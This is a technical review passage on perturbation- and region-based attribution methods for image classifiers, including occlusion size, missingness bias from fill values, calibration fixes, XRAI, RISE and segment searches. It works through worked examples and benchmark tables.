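Region size also matters in other region methods. LIME switches off random sets of segments, and its results depend on the random seed and on how many segments the user cuts the image into. The standard deviation of LIME's average insertion score was about 130 times as large when the number of segments changed as when the seed changed. More segments mean smaller ones, so this is again largely an effect of size, although the outlines of the segments change too.

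A plain gradient map has no such setting, but the methods that clean it up add settings of their own. SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary networks looked stable between 50 and 800 noisy copies, but their individual pixel values still changed considerably. The maps also varied a lot with the strength of the noise. As the number of copies grew, the similarity between the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad map and the robust ResNet's plain gradient map increased up to about 1.4 times. Bansal and colleagues warn that smoothing can therefore make two different classifiers look alike. Some of the similarity may be real, since both networks learned to classify the same kinds of photograph.

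Robust training made SmoothGrad maps much more consistent across settings, but did not clearly do the same for occlusion or LIME. Bansal and colleagues suggest that resistance to tiny pixel changes does not extend to covered squares or segments. This agrees with the path formula, because training that keeps the gradient steady near the original image does little to control it along the rest of the path to the covered image.

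### Recent ways of choosing the size

Many users still fix a single size in advance. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) follows earlier work in using a 16-pixel square moved in steps of 8. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), squares of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 pixels are common, and the choice depends on the resolution the user wants and the available computing power. Neither depends on the size of the evidence in the image. A 5-pixel square was the smallest of the three that left the map of the large tennis ball blank.

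Larger regions save computation but can make the explanation less specific. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) groups the values of machine signals into blocks to explain a network that diagnoses faults. In a simulated signal, smaller blocks separated the contributions of two components, but the largest blocks made them indistinguishable, so the paper advises against very large blocks.

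*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026) combines three sizes by covering squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel and averaging the three drops in the network's score. At one position per pixel, a 224 × 224 image would need 3 × 50,176 = 150,528 runs. Averaging spares the user from picking a size, but it hides how the drop depends on size. An average drop of 0.2 could come from a drop of 0.2 at every size, or from a drop of 0.6 that only the largest square causes. In the second case, covering any small part of the area leaves the score unchanged, but covering the whole area lowers it. Three separate maps would distinguish the two cases without extra runs.

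*Extremal Contours* (2025) describes an algorithm that adjusts a smooth outline to find the smallest region that still preserves the network's internal description of the image, rather than measuring the effect of a region of fixed size. The user can also set different target areas and compare how well the resulting regions preserve that description. The basic method draws only one outline, so an image with several relevant objects would need additional rules to keep their regions apart.

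*MorphoSHAP* (2026) scores shapes extracted from the image itself and labels each with one of eight size levels, according to the share of the image it covers. The labels don't affect which shapes the method extracts. They let a user describe whether a prediction relies on fine or large structures, in terms that apply to images of any resolution.

### Measuring several regions together

None of these sizes captures interactions between distant regions, because standard occlusion covers only one region at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single context, in which everything else is present, and says the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the region are independent of those inside. This is true only if "independent" means that the two groups do not interact in the model. In x1·x2, for example, covering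 x1 gives a score of 1, but the Shapley value of x1 is 0.5, however the two inputs are distributed in the data.

Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for many regions, because the number of contexts doubles with each added region. Some methods therefore cover random sets of regions and estimate each region's effect from the network's outputs. In the comparison by Muzellec and colleagues, two of these methods, RISE and Sobol, scored 0.41 and 0.34 for insertion minus deletion on ResNet50, while occlusion scored 0.20. Muzellec and colleagues say that occlusion accounts poorly for interactions, but their figures do not separate this cause from others. RISE also differs from occlusion in mask shape and in how it combines the outputs, and the deletion and insertion tests change many parts of the image together, which suits methods that do the same. On the second measure, which covers random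 sets of pixels, RISE scored 0.34 and occlusion 0.39.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses the variance of the output to separate the effects of single regions from joint effects. A first-order score measures how much of the variance comes from one region at a time, and a second-order score measures how much comes from two regions together. According to the paper, the first-order score approximates occlusion.

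The two small functions show the limits of this approach. Suppose each input is randomly present half the time. For min(1, x1 + x2), each input alone accounts for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. The shares are the same for x1·x2. The second-order score therefore shows that the inputs interact, but not whether either one is enough or both are required, because a variance has no sign. The first-order score is also only a loose substitute for occlusion, which gives 0 for each input of the first function and 1 for each input of the second.

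The signed interaction formula does make this distinction. Applying it to every pair of squares in a photograph cut into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels requires running the network on the original image, 196 images with one square covered and 19,110 with two covered. At 1,000 images per second, this takes about 20 seconds, but it leaves out interactions among three or more squares.

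## How the filling of the covered region changes the result

A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so covering a region means filling it with something, such as the grey of Zeiler and Fergus's square. An occlusion score therefore mixes the effects of losing the region's content and adding the filling. Suppose covering a flatworm lowers the probability of "flatworm" by 0.5, and covering the bare sand beside it lowers it by 0.2, although the classifier doesn't use the sand. The 0.2 then comes from the filling alone. A uniform error would only raise the whole map evenly, but the error probably differs from place to place, because a black square stands out on snow and almost disappears on a dark coat.

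Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this error missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, they measured how much it distorts a classifier's predictions and the explanations built on them.

### Photographs that turn into crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S. They divided each of 10,000 photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of the squares. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed squares black. For ViT-S, they dropped the tokens of those squares after the model had added the positions and before the attention layers. Attention can process any number of tokens, so the missing squares needed no filling.

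They removed the squares in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. A square's salience was the average value of ResNet-50's gradient saliency map inside it. They used the same order for both models.

When a random half of each photograph was blacked out, ResNet-50 put far too many images into a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These mistakes are understandable, since a photograph with black squares scattered over a regular grid resembles a crossword. The predictions of ViT-S stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. For a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling" under the three orders, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

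ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least salient squares were removed first. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that the black squares caused the changes, rather than the loss of evidence. That argument depends on the gradient ranking, which describes only the effect of small changes and could have ranked useful squares low. The shift towards predicting "crossword puzzle" is stronger evidence, because losing part of a flatworm would not explain that prediction.

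Jain and colleagues tested whether the classifiers still used the visible part of the image by comparing each changed prediction with the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones, while ViT-S's were still related, as a sea slug is to a flatworm.

The results were similar for three other convolutional networks, for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small pixel changes and for irregular segments in place of squares. Filling the squares with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour or random pixels did not solve the problem either. When Jain and colleagues painted squares black for ViT-S instead of dropping its tokens, it showed more bias, but still much less than ResNet-50. The transformer's advantage therefore comes partly from its architecture and partly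 from needing no filling.

In another experiment, closer to how people use such tools, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still listed the same other objects. ResNet-50's lists changed more than ViT-S's. Some changes could be legitimate, since a person is often evidence for nearby objects, but that alone would not explain the difference between the models.

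### LIME with eight colours

LIME depends heavily on filling, because it switches off many regions at once. Jain and colleagues used the 196 squares as its regions, so the linear model that LIME fits to the class scores of the altered images was

S ≈ c + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + w196·z196,

where each z is 1 if the square is visible and 0 if it is off. The weights are the attribution.

The filling can change the weights of the linear model, as an example with two regions shows. Suppose the class score is 5 with both regions visible, 4 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 1 with neither. The fit gives w1 = 3 and w2 = 1. If a black area in the second region lowers the score by a further 2, merely because it looks odd there, the four scores become 5, 2, 2 and −1, and the fit gives w1 = 3 and w2 = 3. Two thirds of the second weight now comes from the black filling, but the user cannot detect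 this from the fit because the linear model fits perfectly both times.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to its lowest or highest value. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of top-ranked squares by dividing the number of squares in both lists by the number in at least one. Two random lists of 20 squares out of 196 share about two squares on average, which gives a score of about 0.05. ResNet-50's explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did. The explanations for ViT-S agreed completely, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so their agreement does not show whether they were right.

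A second test by Jain and colleagues does bear on that. They removed the top-ranked squares, as in the deletion test, and measured how fast the predictions changed. They tried four rankings on each model: the LIME rankings from the model itself, from a twin trained with a different random seed and from the other architecture, plus a random ranking. On ViT-S, the model's own ranking changed the predictions fastest, the twin's came second, and the other two had little effect. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions about equally fast. Black squares could have caused the ResNet-50 result by spoiling the LIME rankings, the test or both.

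### Leaving squares out of the calculation

Dropping tokens is the cleanest remedy in these experiments, but it requires a model that accepts an incomplete set of squares, which a convolutional network doesn't. It can also remove only whole squares of the model's grid. If a 16-pixel square overlaps four grid squares, Jain and colleagues drop all four tokens, which removes an area of 32 by 32 pixels.

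In a September 2026 preprint, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested a related technique on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They removed squares in steps of 5 per cent, either in random order or in the order given by one of six attribution methods, and summarised the model's confidence across these steps as one number. They filled the squares with an extreme black, an extreme white or the darkest value in the scan, or blocked them inside the attention layers.

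| How the squares were removed | Confidence, random order | Confidence, best method's order |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Blocked in the attention layers | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With extreme black, the order made almost no difference. The confidence was close to one third, about what guessing among three classes would give, so the filling seems to have disabled the model wherever it was placed. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that under fixed fillings the methods perform much like random masking. Their results support this for the extreme black, which was darker than anything in the test scans. But when the filling was the darkest value in the scan, the best method differed from random order by 0.153, nearly as much as when attention was blocked (0.176). In this model, a filling within the normal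 range of brightness worked almost as well as no filling. The model was right on only 57 per cent of the 116 test scans, so stronger models may behave differently.

### Training the network on covered images

If black squares are harmful because the network has never seen them, training on them could reduce the harm. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of both models on images with a random half of the squares removed. The new ResNet-50 kept its predictions much longer as squares disappeared, and its own LIME ranking now beat the other three in the removal test. ViT-S, which already handled missing tokens well, hardly changed.

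However, retraining produces a different network, whose explanations may not apply to the original. It may have learned to recognise dogs by their paws because the face was often hidden during training, while the original relies on the face. This problem does not arise if people will use the retrained network itself, which is a reason to train on covered images from the start. Retraining a finished network can take a lot of computation, and someone who has access only to its outputs cannot retrain it at all.

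### Fillings that look more natural

Blurring the region avoids hard edges and strange colours. Jain and colleagues found less bias with blur than with a fixed colour, but they could still roughly tell what a photograph showed when all of it was blurred. A low score could therefore mean that the region is unimportant, or that the blur left enough detail for the classifier to use.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced a region with samples of what could plausibly have been there. An earlier version, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), sets out the algorithm:

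1. Take a small window of the image and a slightly larger one around it. For ImageNet the sizes were 10 and 14 pixels.
2. Use a statistical model of image windows to draw several possible contents for the inner window, given the pixels in the ring around it.
3. Run the classifier on each version and average the probabilities of the class.
4. Subtract the logarithm of the odds after sampling from the logarithm of the original odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p).

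If the probability is 0.9 with the real pixels and averages 0.5 when samples fill the window, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1. The window's score is the difference in log odds, log2(9) − log2(1), or about 3.2. A map that takes 625 runs with a grey square would take 6,250 with ten samples per position.

When the covered window is filled with samples based on its surroundings, it scores highly only if it affects the class and contains detail that is hard to predict from those surroundings. When Zintgraf and colleagues drew samples without regard to the neighbouring pixels, the map marked predictable parts of a saxophone as important. Their preferred maps, which took the neighbouring pixels into account, concentrated more on the object. But a classifier can rely on something predictable. If it recognises a leopard by its fur, and the samples replace fur with similar fur, the probability will barely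 change, and the fur will get a low score even though the classifier relies on it.

Realistic samples don't help with saturation either. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, show that the method can fail on saturated classifiers. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, drawing contents that fit the rest of the input also requires a model of which contents are likely. Errors in that model end up in the map.

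Generative image models can fill larger regions with convincing detail. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses one to test attribution maps. The filled images can still differ from those the network was trained on, which changes the prediction regardless of what was removed. To estimate this effect, the paper also removes randomly chosen pixels. The generator had to fill whole squares because filling scattered single pixels was too unlike the task it was trained on.

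A realistic filling can also add evidence for the class being tested. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If someone removes the snow, a generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with new snow, so the husky probability stays high and the snow seems unimportant. If someone removes the dog, the model fills the gap with more snow, which could even raise the probability. This kind of filling works only if the classifier ignores the background, and whether it does is one of the things an attribution is supposed to reveal.

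Picard and colleagues compared 11 fillings, including noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. A good filling should remove information, which they measured by how far it shrinks the class scores. It should also keep the image familiar to the network, measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The fillings that removed more information produced less familiar images. When a filling covered the whole picture, the network usually still predicted some class with high confidence, so an area that looks empty to a person may still contain information the network uses.

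They then built a filling for each network by adjusting an image until all the inputs to the network's last layer were close to zero, so that only that layer's constants determined the class scores. This filling offered a better compromise between the two standards than the other fillings. But it differs between networks, so two networks' maps no longer measure the same thing about the photograph. A piece of it may also stop being neutral inside a photograph, next to edges that the whole filling didn't have.

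### Correcting the output

Two recent methods adjust the network's scores after covering, rather than the picture. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) proposes *ReCalX*, which adjusts the size of the probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, for example 80 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8. Covering disturbs calibration. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet was badly calibrated with both black and blurred fillings, and with black it was worst when only a small part of the image was covered.

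ReCalX divides all class scores by a number that depends on the share of the image covered. With two class scores of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88, and dividing both scores by 2 lowers it to 0.73. Decker and colleagues found the divisors using 200 images, each covered in ten ways at each level of coverage. For ResNet-50 with black filling, the largest calibration error fell from 0.418 to 0.013. The explanations also changed less when the image changed slightly, though a stable explanation can still be wrong. In a more informative test, on tabular data about electricity prices, they removed the three features that an explanation ranked highest and retrained the model. Its error measure rose by 24 per cent with the original ranking and by 33 per cent with the corrected one, so the features ranked highest after correction mattered more.

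But dividing every score by the same number never changes which class comes first. ReCalX cannot turn "crossword puzzle" back into "flatworm".

MCal, a method from March 2026, can change the order. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer that finds a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible. MCal passes the class scores through one extra linear layer, trained to give the covered scan the same class that the network gave the full one.

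Suppose a network gives a scan a score of 1 for "healthy" and 2 for "tumour", and black squares always add 2 to "healthy". Covering an irrelevant corner gives 3 and 2, so the network wrongly predicts "healthy". A layer that subtracts 2 from "healthy" restores 1 and 2. If the squares cover the tumour and the raw scores are 3 and 0, the corrected scores are 1 and 0, which preserves the fall in the "tumour" score from 2 to 0. This works because the error is the same wherever the squares are. The layer's only input is the scores, so it cannot correct an error that depends on which part of the scan is black.

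Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias by comparing how often the model chooses each class on covered and on full inputs:

bias = sum over all classes of q · log(q/p),

where p is the share of full inputs that the model puts in the class and q the share of covered ones. If two classes each have half of the full inputs and covering shifts the split to 90 and 10 per cent, the bias is about 0.37. On medical images, text and tables, MCal reduced it, and often did better than retraining or changing the architecture. Retraining did best on the brain scans.

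This measure can penalise sensible guesses. If 60 per cent of scans show a tumour and squares hide the whole image, the best guess is always "tumour", but the formula gives that a bias of 0.51. The experiments covered up to 15 of 16 squares, so some of the measured bias may be reasonable guessing. MCal is also trained to give the original answer even when the evidence for it is hidden. Sridhar and colleagues did find that MCal improved explanations by LIME and a related method on the brain scans, which supports it better than the bias score does. MCal still needs access to the class scores, and with 1,000 classes its extra layer has about a million weights, which makes overfitting a risk.

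### Deleting words

In text, one can delete a word and close the gap, but the remaining sentence may be unnatural. Deleting "plot" from "The plot was not bad" leaves "The was not bad", which will rarely appear in a model's training data. Deleting "not" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. The change in the output is then a real effect of the word, but it reflects a reversal of meaning and not only a loss of information. Deletion also shifts every later word to a new position. In their main tests, Sridhar and colleagues replaced words with the placeholder "UNKWORDS", which keeps the positions but inserts a string that ordinary text does not contain. They also tried deletion as a remedy, and found replacement methods inconsistent across their datasets.

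### Larger squares and less familiar images

A plain gradient avoids these problems because it is computed at the actual photograph and needs no filling, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes. Integrated gradients has only part of this advantage, because it also uses gradients computed at darkened versions of the image between its baseline and the photograph.

A larger occluder puts more filling into the image. Zintgraf and colleagues tried a window of one pixel, which leaves the photograph almost unchanged. To their surprise, it still had a measurable effect, but they could make little sense of whether single pixels counted for or against the class. A larger square makes the score easier to interpret, but it generally makes the image less like those the classifier was trained on.

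However, the covered area only roughly predicts the damage. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments with squares up to 56 pixels wide and found missingness bias at every size, but less of it with very large squares. One likely reason is that larger squares create less artificial edge for the same covered area. Covering a quarter of an image 224 pixels wide and high takes 49 squares 16 pixels wide, which have 3,136 pixels of outline if none of them touch. One square 112 pixels wide looks much less like a crossword and covers the same area with 448 pixels of outline.

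Their findings therefore apply most directly to LIME and other methods that cover many regions together. The bias in an ordinary occlusion map is probably smaller, because a sliding square 16 pixels wide covers 0.5 per cent of the image at a time, and one 56 pixels wide covers about 6 per cent. A user can check for this bias by repeating the map with several fill colours, which takes 5,000 runs for eight colours and 625 positions. Wherever the score changes with the colour, it depends partly on the square itself.

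## Regions that follow the outlines in the image

A square occluder can cut across the outlines in an image. One position may cover half an ear and a strip of sky, and its single score mixes the two. Segments avoid some of this mixing because their edges follow changes of colour. LIME uses segments, but it has to fill the ones it switches off. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) instead combines segments with gradients. It scores each input dimension with integrated gradients, then averages the scores inside each segment. This method needs baselines, but it never covers part of the image.

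### From pixel scores to a ranking of regions

XRAI produces its map in five steps:

1. Divide the image into segments with a standard algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. Do this at six scale settings, from 50 for small segments to 1,200 for large ones, and drop any segment smaller than 20 pixels.
2. Widen every segment by 5 pixels, so that it includes both sides of its own edges.
3. Compute integrated gradients from a black baseline and from a white one, and combine the scores.
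4. Start with an empty selection. Find the segment whose unselected pixels have the highest average score, and add it.
5. Repeat step 4 until the selection covers the image or no segments remain. The order in which pixels entered the selection is their ranking.

Each setting divides up the whole image, so segments from different settings overlap, and their total area is about six times that of the image. Kapishnikov and colleagues use several settings so that the result does not depend on one segment size or on the quality of one segmentation.

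Suppose the pixel scores for "dog" total 40 over the face (400 pixels), 100 over the whole dog (2,000 pixels, including the face) and −30 over the grass (3,000 pixels). The averages per pixel are 0.1, 0.05 and −0.01, so the face is added first. The dog's other 1,600 pixels total 60, an average of 0.0375, so they are added second and the grass last.

According to a footnote in the paper, the published results used a different rule from step 4. That rule adds the segment that gives the highest average over the whole selection, which can produce a different order. If the selection has 100 pixels with an average of 4, it adds a segment with 10 new pixels averaging 1 (new average 3.7) before one with 100 new pixels averaging 2 (new average 3.0). The rule in step 4 adds the larger segment first and, according to the footnote, can produce better results.

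Using both a black and a white baseline corrects a known fault in integrated gradients. The method multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline. In one photograph, the centre of a black beetle got no attribution while the bright background did. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1, so with both baselines its brightness alone doesn't lower its score.

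The scores keep their signs, which matters when a picture contains two classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the scores for "cat" added up to a positive number inside a box around the cat and a negative number inside a box around the dog. The plain gradient highlighted both animals, whichever class the researchers chose.

Kapishnikov and colleagues justify summing the attributions in a segment by completeness, but completeness fixes only the total over the whole image. A segment's sum need not equal the effect of removing that segment, as the example of min(1, x1 + x2) showed for single inputs. The sum is the segment's share of the output under one particular way of dividing the output among pixels.

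### What averaging removes and what it leaves

The argument for regions begins with a simulation by Kapishnikov and colleagues. They constructed random functions of two pixels that all peak at the same point, where the output is 1 and any small change in either pixel lowers it sharply. Both pixels matter equally there, but integrated gradients gave one pixel a score of zero for some of the functions, because the path from the baseline crosses areas where the function's behavior is unrelated to the peak. The sum of the two scores did not have this problem. However, the two pixels are the entire input, so completeness guarantees their sum, and the result does not show that sums over part of an image are reliable.

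A more general reason comes from statistics. Suppose each pixel's score is a true value plus a random error with standard deviation σ, independent of the other errors. The error of an average over n pixels then has the standard deviation

σ/√n.

For a region of 16 by 16 pixels, n is 256 and the error shrinks to one sixteenth.

Errors at neighbouring pixels are unlikely to be independent, though. If every pair of errors in the region has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

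σ · √((1 + (n − 1)·ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.1 and n = 256, this is 0.32·σ, so the error shrinks to about a third instead of a sixteenth. Making the region four times as large hardly helps, because the error can't fall below √0.1·σ, which is also about 0.32·σ. There is some reason to expect correlated errors in photographs. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports correlations of 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between indirect ones in CIFAR-10 images. These figures apparently describe pixel values, not errors in scores, but integrated gradients multiplies by a quantity that depends on the pixel value, so some of the similarity carries over.

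Averaging over a region cancels some errors better than independent ones. Max-pooling adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient without changing the total over each pooling block, so averaging over a region larger than a block removes most of the pattern.

Averaging cannot remove an error that has the same sign everywhere. With only a black baseline, the average score over a black beetle is zero however many pixels it covers, and correcting this required a second baseline. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) that most existing solutions to the noise address its symptoms by reducing noise in the resulting scores. Averaging over segments also works this way.

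Averaging also shrinks the true score if the region contains pixels that don't matter. If only 16 of the 256 pixels have a true score of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is one sixteenth. Independent errors shrink by the same factor of 16, so the average is no easier to tell from noise than the score of one relevant pixel. Averaging helps most when the pixels in a region play the same part in the prediction. Pixels on the same surface of an object are more likely to do this than pixels in a square, which is the best argument for using segments instead of squares.

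### How XRAI performed

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested maps on ImageNet validation images with a version of the insertion test. They blurred a photograph, sharpened the pixels that ranked highest in a map, and recorded whether the network gave the correct class. They plotted accuracy against the compressed file size of the partly sharpened picture, as a fraction of the original's, and used the area under the curve as the score. In a second experiment, they compared the maps with hand-made outlines of the objects.

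| Map | Accuracy score, ResNet-50 | Accuracy score, Inception | Agreement with object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.579 | 0.634 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients, black only | 0.527 | 0.576 | 0.710 |
| Gradient | 0.532 | 0.543 | not given |
| Edges in the picture | 0.552 | 0.514 | not given |
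| Random | 0.473 | 0.401 | not given |

The most informative comparison is between the first and third rows, because both maps start from integrated gradients with the same two baselines. Grouping the attributions into segments raised the accuracy score by 0.15 on ResNet-50 and by 0.09 on Inception.

Some of this gain comes from using file size as the measure. Sharp pixels scattered over a blurred picture compress badly, so a speckled map produces a larger file than a compact region with the same number of pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size because plotting accuracy against area would heavily penalise connected regions. They chose it partly because readers find cluttered pictures harder to take in, which has no bearing on faithfulness. They also see it as a strength of the test that its ranking matches how good the maps look.

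Grad-CAM did about as well as XRAI on accuracy. When the researchers tracked class probability instead, Grad-CAM did slightly better on ResNet-50, with 0.760 against 0.749. Its regions come from a coarse layer inside the network and ignore the outlines in the photograph. XRAI's clear lead is in the last column, which measures agreement with object outlines. This fits the idea that following outlines improves the match to objects more than it improves the choice of regions that matter to the prediction.

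It is also doubtful that a map should match an object's outline. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) uses similar scores but acknowledges that they assume the ideal map covers the whole object, while a classifier may need only the face. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) found that explanations often mark only small distinctive parts of an object, and treats the mismatch as a reason for distrust. But if the classifier uses only those parts, a map that marks only them is accurate.

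### Random masks and optimised masks

Regions can also come from chance. In RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is visible or black with equal probability. They enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, shift it by a random amount and run the network on the masked photograph. After thousands of such masks, a pixel's score is the average probability of the class over the masks that left it visible:

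score = (sum over all masks of probability × visibility of the pixel) / (number of masks × average visibility).

If a pixel on a bird's head is visible in four masks and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, its score is their average, 0.8. A patch of sky visible in four masks with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.4. An irrelevant pixel doesn't score zero, because it is sometimes visible together with the bird, so only differences between scores are informative.

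On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.727 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.108 for deletion, where lower is better. A sliding square 64 pixels wide scored 0.662 and 0.142, but it needed only 441 positions, while RISE used 8,000 masks. Some RISE maps still had a noisy background, which Petsiuk and colleagues attribute partly to the limited number of masks.

The shape of the masks seems to matter more than how the attribution is calculated from the outputs. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) combined different segmentations, sampling methods and attribution calculations, including those of RISE and LIME. The calculation had little effect on performance. The segmentation, the sampling method and the number of samples each had a larger effect, and smooth edges improved every method.

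Fong and Vedaldi let an optimisation choose the region. It searches for a blurring mask that minimises

λ · (amount of the image blurred) + (probability of the class after blurring),

so it looks for the smallest region whose loss destroys the prediction. Each of 300 steps adjusts the mask using the gradient. Without further restrictions, the search found ways to fool the network rather than hide the object. In one case the mask drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp marks in the sky and left the pole, the actual object, in view. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, penalised abrupt changes in it, and shifted it slightly at random during the search.

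For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar full of sauce. The researchers then blurred each object by hand and confirmed that blurring the spoon lowered the label's probability more. They suggest that the training photographs of this class contain more spoons than jars. On 5,000 images, simplified versions of the masks also lowered the probability quickly when a constant colour or noise replaced the blur, so the regions did not depend on using blur. Because the masks are smooth, the method gave no clear region for very small objects.

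### Searching for a small set of segments

Another group of methods looks for a few segments that are enough to preserve the prediction. The simplest is a greedy search, which starts from a blank image, reveals each segment on its own and keeps the one that gives the class the highest score. It then tries adding each remaining segment, keeps the best one, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. With 64 segments, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report about 4,080 network runs per image for this search, or roughly two per trial.

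A greedy search can miss segments that raise the score only when they are revealed together. If a classifier recognises a bicycle only when two wheels are visible, revealing one wheel raises the score no more than revealing a piece of road, so the first choice is arbitrary. Gu and colleagues therefore start with a different search, TRACE. It draws random sets of a fixed number of segments, keeps the sets with the highest scores, makes their segments more likely to be drawn in the next round and repeats. Five rounds of 32 sets, the example in their calculations, take 160 runs. The best set can serve as the explanation, or the greedy search can continue from it.

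| Network | Search | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |

Starting with TRACE improved the insertion score and required somewhat fewer runs, but it worsened the deletion score on both of these convolutional networks. On a larger vision transformer, the insertion score rose from 0.843 to 0.868. PhaseWin, a faster search, needs only about 1,750 runs on ResNet-101 and reaches an insertion score of 0.804.

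High insertion scores are partly a result of the method's design, because the search maximises the probability of the class when only the selected segments are visible, which is what the insertion test measures. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that score well on both deletion and insertion. Such scores show that the optimisation worked, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness than a good score on a test the method never used. Picard and colleagues show that the ranking of methods on these tests depends strongly on what fills the missing pixels.

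Gu and colleagues also used TRACE on models that answer questions about pictures. They took 270 cases that one such model had answered wrongly and showed it only the segments that TRACE selected. The model then answered 255 of them correctly. This is useful for repairing answers, but TRACE searched specifically for segments that favour the correct answer, so the result shows that such segments exist but not what caused the original mistakes.

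The methods differ in cost and in the origin of their regions:

| Method | What shapes the regions | Computation per map |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | Outlines in the photograph | Two sets of integrated gradients, usually 20 to 300 gradients each |
| RISE | Chance | 4,000 to 8,000 runs |
| Fong and Vedaldi | Optimisation with smoothness rules | 300 steps, each with a gradient |
| Greedy search | Outlines in the photograph | About 4,080 runs |

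One can also combine gradients with covered regions. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, did this for networks that label every pixel of an image. If g is a pixel's score from a gradient-based map and r is the score of the grid square around it, their combined score is

0.65 · g · (1 + 0.35·r) + 0.35 · r.

In a square with r = 0.5, a pixel with g = 0.8 gets 0.79 and a pixel with g = 0 gets 0.18, so the map keeps detail inside the square. The combination beat the better gradient method on a deletion test in all 17 runs. Covering squares alone did better than the combination, but the test favours that method because the test also covers pixels. The gradient maps were the fastest to compute and the most stable when the image changed slightly.

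### Outlines that owe nothing to the classifier

The main objection to XRAI, LIME and the segment searches is that the outlines come from the photograph. A segmentation algorithm draws the same outline around a dog whatever network is under study. Suppose a segment of 2,000 pixels contains the whole dog, and a classifier relies only on 100 of them, which show fur texture and have a score of 1 each. The segment's average score is 0.05. If the background averages zero, the map shows a complete, sharply outlined dog. A second classifier that gives every pixel of the dog a score of 0.05 produces the same map.

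XRAI's use of six segmentation scales partly solves this problem. If one of the small segments contains just the 100 pixels of fur, its average is 1 and it enters the ranking before the rest of the dog. This works for an eye or a patch of distinctive colour, but not for a texture spread thinly over the body or for a few edges, which no segment isolates. Kapishnikov and colleagues stress that nothing in XRAI explicitly favours segments that match human perception. That is true of the selection rule, but colour segments tend to match objects anyway because objects often differ in colour from their surroundings.

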